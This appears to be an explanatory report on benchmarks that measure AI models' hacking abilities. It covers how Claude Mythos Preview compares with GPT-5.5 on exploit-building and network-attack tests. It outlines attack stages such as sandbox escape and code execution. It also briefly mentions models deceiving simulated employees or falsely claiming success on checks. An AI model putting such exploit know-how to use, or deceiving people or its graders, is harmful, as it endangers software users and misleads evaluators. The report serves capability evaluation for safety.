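# Choosing benchmarks to measure AI cyber-capability progress across model versions

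## What do cyber benchmarks measure, and how is progress between two models read from them?

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of computer-security tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use them to estimate how well an AI model can attack or defend software. The models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can also write programs and operate a computer. During a test, the model usually works as an agent. Software called the scaffold passes the model's commands to a machine and returns the output until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. The score is usually the share of tasks solved.

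AI developers release new models every few months. Developers, governments and companies that defend networks all want to know how much better each model is at hacking than the one before. They can run both models through the same benchmark, but what they can learn from the scores depends on which part of an attack the tasks cover and who set and ran the test. It also depends, more than one might expect, on how progress is calculated from the two scores.

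### The stages of an attack

An attack begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A common example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold and overwrites the data next to it. Finding a vulnerability can mean searching millions of lines of code.

To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate abilities in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and there is good evidence for separating them. An input that crashes a program proves that the vulnerability is real, but a crash alone gives the attacker no control. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes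 the remaining steps as a ladder. The attacker turns the crash into a reliable way of reading or changing part of the program's memory, extends that control past the program's defences, and finally runs code of their own choosing. Lee and Brumley gave eight publicly available models 41 known vulnerabilities. Each model reached the vulnerable code in at least 38 cases, and the best triggered 27 of the vulnerabilities, but in the standard set-up none ran its own code.

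The third stage is operating across a network. The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds the data they want, so they have to map the network, collect passwords and move from one machine to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that real attacks chain dozens of steps over several machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Mistakes accumulate over that many steps. The security firm Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench*, a description of a test, that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they must put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

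A model's skill in one kind of security work is a poor guide to its skill in another. Stanford AI Lab scored five agents on BountyBench, which separately tests how well they exploit and repair the same systems. OpenAI's Codex CLI had the highest repair score, 90%, and the lowest exploitation score, 32.5%. Ranking the agents by a single "cyber" score would therefore have shown little about either ability.

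### The main kinds of test

Many early benchmarks borrowed the capture-the-flag (CTF) format from human competitions, in which a player solves a self-contained hacking puzzle to recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering cryptography, web security, forensics and other fields. The agent gets a task description, some starter files and a machine with standard security tools. In many tasks it can also reach a separate server that holds the real flag. It scores 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. Because the models of 2024 failed most of the tasks, *Cybench* also breaks each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the account credentials, and gives partial credit for those. A flag is easy to check and hard to dispute, but Zhang and colleagues concede that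 each puzzle typically tests one skill in isolation.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces puzzles with 1,507 past vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service found in 188 real software projects. In the main version of the test, the agent receives the source code from before the repair and a description of the vulnerability, including its type and rough location. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Without the check against the repaired version, an agent could earn credit by accidentally triggering a different vulnerability in the same program. Agents did trigger others in these tests, ten of which were previously unknown.

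CyberGym has four levels, which give the agent different information and so test different skills. At level 0, the agent gets no description and must find the vulnerability itself. At level 3, it gets the location of the crash and the repair, so much of the work is reading the repair and working backwards. Level 1, the main version, doesn't test whether the agent can find a vulnerability unaided or do more with it than cause a crash. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), combines discovery, reproduction and repair in one test of 920 vulnerabilities.

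Two benchmarks from May 2026 start roughly where CyberGym stops. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. The agent receives each vulnerability's description and patch, and V8 runs with its normal defences on. Automatic checks then credit the agent with up to 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code. The checks use fresh random values each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an earlier address.

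*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) favours breadth, with 898 instances from everyday programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that already triggers the vulnerability, and by default it does not see the fix. To pass, it must retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could reach, and an AI judge must agree that it used the assigned vulnerability. The second condition removes many results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, retrieved 210 secrets but received credit for 120. ExploitGym's headline scores also come from runs with the standard defences off, so they are not directly comparable with ExploitBench's.

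Cyber ranges cover the last stage. A range is a simulated network in which the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in 9 milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of complete runs. The network has no active defenders, and an agent pays no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so success shows that an agent can attack weakly defended networks. Irregular's CyScenarioBench fills part of this gap with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive.

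Open-ended work on real systems is more realistic, but it has no answer key, which makes results much harder to compare between models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, the model found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities curl still contains, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The number of vulnerabilities found also rises with spending. Epoch AI notes that Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on a similar budget.

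| Kind of test | Example | What the model receives | What counts as success | Who built it | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF suite | Cybench, 40 tasks | Task description, starter files, a machine with security tools | The correct flag | Stanford researchers | Yes, with the code |
| Reproduction of known vulnerabilities | CyberGym, 1,507 vulnerabilities | Source code before the repair and a description (level 1) | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one | UC Berkeley researchers | Yes; all come from past vulnerabilities in real projects |
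| Exploit building | ExploitBench, 41 vulnerabilities | Source code, description and the repair; defences on | Up to 16 capabilities, each checked automatically | Carnegie Mellon and the security firm Bugcrowd | Yes, with the code |
| Exploit building | ExploitGym, 898 instances | Source code, description and a triggering input; defences off by default | A secret retrieved through the assigned vulnerability | Four academic institutions, with feedback from AI developers | The vulnerabilities are past ones in real software; complete exploits are mostly not available |
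| Cyber range | The Last Ones, 32 steps | Access to a simulated network, and attack tools | Steps completed; complete runs | AISI, with the security firm SpecterOps | AISI has published a description |
| Cyber range | CyScenarioBench | A simulated organisation and an objective | A complete run | Irregular | No |
| Open-ended work | Project Glasswing's search of curl | Real, current software | A new vulnerability that the maintainers accept | Nobody; the target is in use | The software is; there are no set tasks |

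*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) criticized existing benchmarks for missing critical steps, such as chaining exploits and command and control, which is the attacker's continuing communication with machines already taken over. The criticism is partly out of date, because the paper's list of benchmarks left out AISI's ranges and CyScenarioBench, and ExploitBench came later. It still applies to anyone who relies only on CTFs and reproduction tests.

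### Who wrote the test, who ran it, and who can see it

The phrase "external benchmark" conflates three questions: who wrote the tasks, who ran the model on them, and whether the tasks are public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) introduced ExploitBench as an independent benchmark, and its authors do work outside the AI developers. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's site, states that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself. Anthropic then gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them, which is a real safeguard but a weaker one than having them run the models. Bugcrowd also offers environments for training models at such tasks, in partnership with AI developers, so the benchmark's authors are not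 entirely separate from AI developers commercially.

ExploitGym had a similar division of labour. Academic researchers designed it, and Anthropic ran two of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Only a Claude-based judge decided which exploits counted in those runs, whereas two judges from different developers scored the other models' runs and human reviewers settled disagreements. This difference probably had a small effect, since the Claude judge made only two errors in an audit of 58 exploits, both times giving credit when it shouldn't have. A bigger problem is that the published accounts conflict. Wang and colleagues report in the ExploitGym paper that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models ran with identical prompts.

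Developers routinely run widely cited benchmarks. CyberGym scores, for example, appear in the system cards (developers' reports on their own models) of the Claude, Kimi and GLM families. However, the same benchmark can be run in different ways. CVE-Bench contains 40 vulnerable web applications, but OpenAI uses only 34 of them, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI withholds both the source code and any description of the vulnerability from the model. Some outside bodies also run public tests. Princeton HAL publishes results for agents on Cybench, including the spread between repeated runs. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, lists each model's score alongside its cost and the amount of text it used.

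Irregular wrote CyScenarioBench and keeps it private, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google publish scores on it in their reports. Anthropic, its Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, an outside research training programme, developed SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal simulated funds from blockchain programs. Anthropic ran its own models on the test and later released the tasks publicly. AISI sets and runs its own evaluations, but its CTF suite includes adapted public puzzles as well as custom ones it commissioned, according to an AISI speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

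Outside authors have less reason to pick tasks that favor one developer's model, and outside testers have less reason to put more effort into one model than another. Anyone can check public tasks for broken questions and repeat the measurement, but the tasks or their solutions may end up in a model's training data (contamination). Private tasks reduce that risk, but readers have to take them more on trust. When Epoch AI used results from a private web-exploit test by the security company XBOW, it could not confirm any details beyond the published chart.

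### Ways of stating an improvement

Suppose a new model raises the score from 10% to 25% on one benchmark and from 80% to 95% on another. On which benchmark did it improve more?

Both gains are 15 percentage points. The relative gain is larger on the first benchmark, where the new model succeeds 2.5 times as often as its predecessor, compared with about 1.2 times as often on the second.

The remaining measure uses the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A 10% success rate means odds of 1:9, and 25% means 1:3, so the odds on the first benchmark have tripled. On the second, they have risen from 4:1 to 19:1, a factor of 4.75. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns factors into differences. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the improvement is the new value minus the old one.

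| Measure | 10% → 25% | 80% → 95% | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +15 | +15 | Neither |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.5 | 1.19 | The first |
| Change in log-odds | +1.10 | +1.56 | The second |

The same two pairs of scores therefore lead to three different conclusions, all arithmetically correct. The difference in percentage points shows how many more tasks in this set were solved. The ratio shows how much more often an attempt succeeds. Log-odds also take failures into account, and on the second benchmark the failure rate fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%. For someone who needs the model to work reliably, that can be the bigger change.

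Log-odds have no finite value at 0% or 100%, and close to either end a single task can change them a lot. On a 40-task test such as Cybench, going from 20 solved tasks to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 38 to 39 adds 0.72. A large gain near the top may therefore come from one lucky run. It may also be hard to interpret if faulty tasks put the achievable maximum below 100%. Ratios can't be computed when the earlier score is zero, as with The Last Ones, which no model had completed before Mythos Preview.

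The choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. In the ExploitBench results that Bugcrowd presented at a trade conference, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 capabilities out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, a ratio of 1.8. But Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 on two, a ratio of more than ten. Epoch AI charts the average, which includes partial progress that an attacker might not be able to use. The top-tier count gives a model that stops one step short of the top tier the same score as one that makes no progress.

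Two further measures translate scores into time. "Months ahead of trend" compares a model with a line fitted to earlier models. If the model reached a score in April that the line would have reached in November, it is seven months ahead. Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview is also seven months, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Months are easy to understand, but the number depends on how steep the line is. A model 6 points above the line is six months ahead if the index has been rising by 12 points a year, but three months ahead if it has been rising by 24.

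A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Cybench contains a rough forerunner of this measure. Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the first human team in the competition took to solve each puzzle, and the times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Progress between two models can then be reported as a rise from minutes to hours, which means more to most readers than a change in percentage. Human times from different tests are not directly comparable, though, because Cybench's come from the fastest team in a contest, whereas AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long the work would take.

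## How large an advance was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About four weeks later, *How good is Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog Point Estimate, put the model less than one month ahead of the trend in earlier models' scores. On 11 June, Epoch AI put it seven months ahead. Both analyses relied on published scores and compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of the announcement. They disagree largely because two harder tests appeared between the two dates, and partly because the first outside testers had an early checkpoint, a version saved before training ended.

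### Anthropic's claim and the tests behind it

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One that it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In the system card, Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

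Carlini and colleagues searched real software for unreported vulnerabilities because Mythos Preview had mostly saturated their existing benchmarks. A high score on known vulnerabilities may also reflect memory, and a model cannot remember a vulnerability that nobody has reported. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the program. Separate runs started from different files, and a final run checked whether each report was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

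Searches like these have no answer key, so Anthropic relied mainly on two of its own tests for comparable numbers. The better-known test uses crashes that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found in Firefox 147. Mozilla had since fixed the vulnerabilities behind them. The model receives 50 categories of crash and has to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere, which JavaScript alone does not allow. It makes five attempts per category, 250 in all. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 attempts and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

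The gain in reliability was huge, but the test showed it on only a handful of vulnerabilities and without the browser's process sandbox, an important defence that normally confines an exploit. Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two vulnerabilities, whichever category the attempt started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview again beat the older models. In total it exploited four different vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

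The other test comes closer to the full claim, because the model starts without a known vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each had one crash at the third step and none higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. It also produced 595 crashes across the bottom two steps, while each older model produced between 150 and 175 at the first step and about 100 at the second.

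Anthropic also reported results on two public benchmarks. On a 35-task subset of Cybench, Mythos Preview solved every task in all ten trials, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative. On CyberGym, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later used a revised figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gain from 16 points to 9.

These comparisons included only Anthropic's own models, which turned out to be an important limitation. They showed that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, but not whether it was far better than the best model from OpenAI or Google.

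Anthropic met a similar problem when it measured general ability. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, into one index and found that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Claude Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Point Estimate read Anthropic's chart as placing the model five to seven months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's own models. On Epoch AI's public index, which covers all developers, its lead was about one month.

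### An estimate of less than one month

For cyber skills, Point Estimate used only public, quantitative results that allowed a comparison with released models. Four sources met that condition:

- AISI's CTF tasks, in three tiers of difficulty (models had long since saturated a fourth, the easiest)
- The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, scored by the average number of steps completed
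- CTI-REALM-50, a Microsoft benchmark in which a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them
- CyberGym

For each test with enough earlier scores, the author took the best scores achieved before Mythos Preview, converted them to log-odds and fitted a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·t

Here p is the score, t is the release date in months, a is the line's starting level and b is its slope. For a model released at t₀ with score p₀, the lead over the trend is

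[ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − a] / b − t₀

The first term is the date on which the line reaches the model's score.

The slope is uncertain because each test has only a few earlier models, so the author refitted each line many times to resampled data and took the median lead across the tests in each round. The central estimate of Mythos Preview's lead was 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6. For GPT-5.5, it was 1.36 months, with a 90th percentile of 4.8, on the tests that had results for it. The author called the exercise a sanity check and warned that the figures depend on statistical assumptions that may not hold.

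CyberGym was the strongest evidence against a leap. Most of the other tests had so few earlier scores that a lead of several months would also have fitted the data. CyberGym had enough earlier scores to make such a lead unlikely, and Mythos Preview's score was almost exactly on the trend line. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, a difference of about 20 tasks out of 1,507.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also performed similarly on AISI's hardest CTF tasks. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In AISI's later comparison, which The Decoder covered, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the models, so I wouldn't read anything into which model came out ahead.

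The most striking headline in April came from The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. But Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt, so only a modest improvement was needed to complete them all. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16, while GPT-5.5 was almost exactly level with Mythos Preview.

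Point Estimate's use of the median also affects the result. Suppose five tests show leads of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12 months. The median is 1 month and the mean is 3. If the last lead were 24 months, the median would still be 1. Using the median protects the estimate against one faulty test, but it also hides exceptional performance in one skill when a model is ordinary at the rest. Later evidence suggests that this roughly describes Mythos Preview.

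### Epoch AI's estimate of seven months

On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't rule out a smaller difference between the models. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits.

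Point Estimate's 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, is below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. That figure accounts for uncertainty in the trend lines, but not for the possibility that other tests would give different results. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to large jumps on four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, which tests the ability to steal simulated funds from blockchain programs. Point Estimate had results for only one of these, the cyber ranges, and only from the early checkpoint.

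| Test and measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Did Point Estimate have this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, vulnerabilities reproduced | 83.1% | 81.8% | Yes |
| AISI's expert CTF tasks, success rate | 68.6% (73% in AISI's April report) | 71.4% | Yes |
| The Last Ones, complete runs | 3 of 10 (early), 6 of 10 (newer) | 3 of 10 | Early checkpoint only |
| Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, complete runs | 0 (early), 3 of 10 (newer) | 0 of 10 | Early checkpoint only |
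| ExploitGym, assigned vulnerability exploited | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | No |
| ExploitBench, ran its own code, standard set-up | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 | No |

For The Last Ones, Point Estimate gave GPT-5.5 two complete runs, where AISI's May report gives three.

### Did the first set of tests measure the claimed skill?

Anthropic had claimed a large improvement in finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software and building exploits for them. None of the tests behind the 0.75-month estimate requires a model to do that. CTF tasks are puzzles designed to be solved. According to Anthropic's system card, the private ranges that outside partners used contain weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. CTI-REALM-50 measures defence. CyberGym provides a description of a known vulnerability and only requires the model to trigger a crash. Two models could therefore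 score the same on all of these tests and still differ greatly in their ability to exploit a browser vulnerability.

Point Estimate left out Anthropic's zero-day case studies because they offered no quantitative comparison with released models. That rule is reasonable, but it excluded most of the evidence for the claim and kept evidence about related skills. There was also no better alternative at the time, since Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released the results in April, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure what the model could do.

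ExploitBench changed that in mid-May. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs of up to 300 turns on each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A turn is one round of thinking plus one command. V8 has its own sandbox, which keeps a corrupted web page away from the rest of the program's memory. The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model took to each stage in at least one run of the standard set-up.

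| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the vulnerable code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the vulnerability | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the models widens at later stages of an attack. At the triggering stage, where CyberGym stops, Mythos Preview succeeded on 1.4 times as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5.5. Beyond the sandbox, it succeeded on more than ten times as many. Lee and Brumley also argue that the weaker models did not fail simply because they ran out of turns. The models' failed runs stopped with widely varying amounts of the budget left, whereas a shortage of turns should have left most of them at the limit.

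The more widely quoted ExploitBench result, 21 vulnerabilities to 2, pools different set-ups. Lee and Brumley ran a variant in which the scaffold sends reminders, such as to keep going if the model stops early. These reminders are automatic, though Infosecurity Magazine called them human hints. With them, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 vulnerabilities. Cheng and colleagues get 21 by combining the variants with and without reminders, which gives the model six attempts at each vulnerability. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in either variant. It succeeded only with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, with one success in the preprint of 15 May and two on the public scoreboard a week later. The cleanest comparison is therefore 18 to 0.

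Lee adds an expert's impression to the counts. Mythos Preview carried out one exploit plan that he and the developer of an existing exploit had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

The gap is much smaller on ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 with 120. Mythos Preview led on everyday programs (107 to 71) and on V8 (38 to 27), but GPT-5.5 led on the Linux kernel (22 to 12). Including secrets that the models retrieved through a different vulnerability raises the totals to 226 and 210.

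V8 appears in both benchmarks, which helps to explain the difference. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27 on V8 in ExploitGym's main results, which come from runs with V8's sandbox switched off. In ExploitBench, which leaves the sandbox on, it leads by 18 to 0. The comparison isn't exact, because the two benchmarks use different sets of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 used its own developer's scaffold in ExploitGym. Still, it suggests that a lot of Mythos Preview's advantage comes from getting past modern defences. ExploitGym's two-hour limit may also have narrowed the gap. Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 70, so the limit probably interrupted Mythos Preview more often.

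ExploitGym also shows that the size of the advance depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. Opus 4.6 managed 15 exploits and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already available, managed 54. Mythos Preview produced more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6, but about three times as many as GPT-5.4, the best earlier model from any developer. That is a big step in a few months, though much smaller than Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6 would suggest.

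SCONE-bench adds less to the comparison with GPT-5.5, because Anthropic's published results cover only its own models. In the updated version, Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million from 12 blockchain programs, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference largely to Mythos Preview being the only model that exploited every program. Because the programs differ greatly in value, exploiting one more can add millions of dollars to a model's total.

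### Scores near the limit

Point Estimate called CyberGym a good, unsaturated benchmark, but Epoch AI suspects that it is essentially saturated. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability, so it treated 95% as the maximum score, though it thinks the true maximum may be lower. Part of its reasoning is that, according to Anthropic, the best models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any vulnerability counts. Many of the remaining failures would then be crashes from the wrong vulnerability, and the test's instructions are not very clear that these count as failures.

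If Epoch AI is right, scores of 83.1% and 81.8% are evidence that both models are good at this task, but very little evidence about which is better. The argument that Mythos Preview was on trend would also be weaker, because a line fitted to log-odds assumes that scores can keep rising towards 100%. Even an enormously improved model would have landed near the line if the test left it no room to score higher.

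AISI ran into the same problem with its shorter tasks. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used its suite of narrow tasks to estimate time horizons at an 80% success rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts the suite at 95 tasks. AISI had estimated in February that the time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were substantially above that trend.

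It is hard to say how far above trend the models were, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit on how much text it could use. When a model almost never fails, the data can't show the limit of its ability. AISI's time horizons therefore support the view that both models were ahead of trend, contrary to Point Estimate's reading, but they can't show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5.

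### Two checkpoints with the same name

Anthropic's system card states that outside partners tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview. AISI's April results come from an early checkpoint, and so does the Microsoft result, according to Epoch AI. The organisations in Project Glasswing received a later, stronger checkpoint on 7 April. Comparisons between AISI's first results and GPT-5.5's therefore used a weaker model than the one those organisations received. Epoch AI judges the early version very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so people who called the two models equal had read the scores correctly.

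AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of that range, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

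Ten runs each is a small sample, though. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed six runs and GPT-5.5 completed three. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get six or more of those nine completions by chance about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result also favors Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI had to leave it out of its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

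AISI concludes that big jumps in ability do not always need a new model release. A name and a score are therefore not enough to compare models, since two models with different abilities can share a name.

### What remains of the sceptics' case

The new tests provide much less evidence about finding vulnerabilities than about exploiting them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both specify which vulnerability the model should use. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which models must find a vulnerability and then exploit it as far as they can. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, but again there are no published scores for other developers' models.

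Some evidence also suggests that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI reports a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. But it makes the discoveries harder to credit to a leap in ability, especially since spending on the search also rose. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. So the part of Anthropic's original claim about finding vulnerabilities still lacks a good public test.

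The evidence on exploit building also has limits. The widest gap comes from a single program, V8, and Brumley warned against extrapolating from it to other software, such as web applications. On ExploitGym, which covers far more software, GPT-5.5 was not far behind Mythos Preview and did better on the kernel.

The choice of release date also makes Mythos Preview look further ahead. Point Estimate dated other models from the day anyone could use them, but it dated Mythos Preview from its announcement because Anthropic had restricted access to it. If the lead is measured by when an ability becomes generally available, it shrinks by a month for each month that access is restricted.

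Point Estimate put GPT-5.5's price per token, the unit of text by which developers charge, at about a quarter to a fifth of Mythos Preview's. AISI's charts give each model the same number of tokens, so Mythos Preview's budget is several times larger in dollars. The post suggests that GPT-5.5 might do substantially better at equal cost. ExploitBench limits turns instead of tokens, and an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, a similar ratio.

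Whether the cheaper model is the better buy depends on the task. At those average prices, Mythos Preview's 123 standard runs on ExploitBench cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each vulnerability on which it ran its own code. GPT-5.5's standard runs cost about $6,300, and it did not do this on any vulnerability. With Codex CLI, its average cost fell to $10 a run, so all 123 runs cost about $1,200 and produced one success. That is slightly cheaper per success than Mythos Preview, but the vulnerability was also an easy one for Mythos Preview, which exploited it in all three runs at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5 is the better buy for puzzles, crashes and the simpler network attacks, where the two models score about the same. Its cost on the other 17 V8 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview fully exploited is unknown so far, because it did not succeed on any of them in Lee and Brumley's runs.

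## Why do widely cited benchmarks stop registering improvement?

A benchmark can register an improvement only on tasks that the older model fails and the newer one can pass. Such tasks run out when models solve nearly everything (saturation), and Cybench is the clearest case of this. Sometimes the solutions have entered the training data, so a model can pass without having the skill (contamination). Some tasks are also faulty, and even a perfect model would fail them. Faulty tasks may have contributed to the near-tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on CyberGym.

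### Cybench, from launch to saturation

When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in August 2024, they intended it to stay relevant "for years to come" and planned to add tasks as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models they tested, solved 7 of the 40 tasks without hints. About eighteen months later, Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated.

| Model | Released | Success rate per attempt | After Anthropic's correction |
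|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | – |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (announced) | 100% | – |

The table isn't a clean trend because its scores come from three testers who used different scaffolds. The o3-mini score was the highest of nine that Princeton HAL measured in its own runs, and the later scores are Anthropic's. A version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 7.5% in Zhang and colleagues' runs and 0% in Princeton HAL's. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, five points below Anthropic's figure. But differences of that size can't explain a rise from 17.5% to 100%.

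Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that current benchmarks could no longer track the progress of its models. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was considering whether to report capture-the-flag (CTF) results at all. By September, its system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, highlighted ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and Anthropic's own tests on Firefox and open-source projects.

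Anthropic used the word "saturated" loosely in February when it applied it to all its cyber tests, including CyberGym, where Opus 4.6 had scored only 66%. Mythos Preview scored 83% two months later, so CyberGym could still register improvement. Opus 4.6 had also failed to solve 4 of the 49 challenges in Anthropic's own CTF charts after 30 attempts at each, two in cryptography and two in exploitation.

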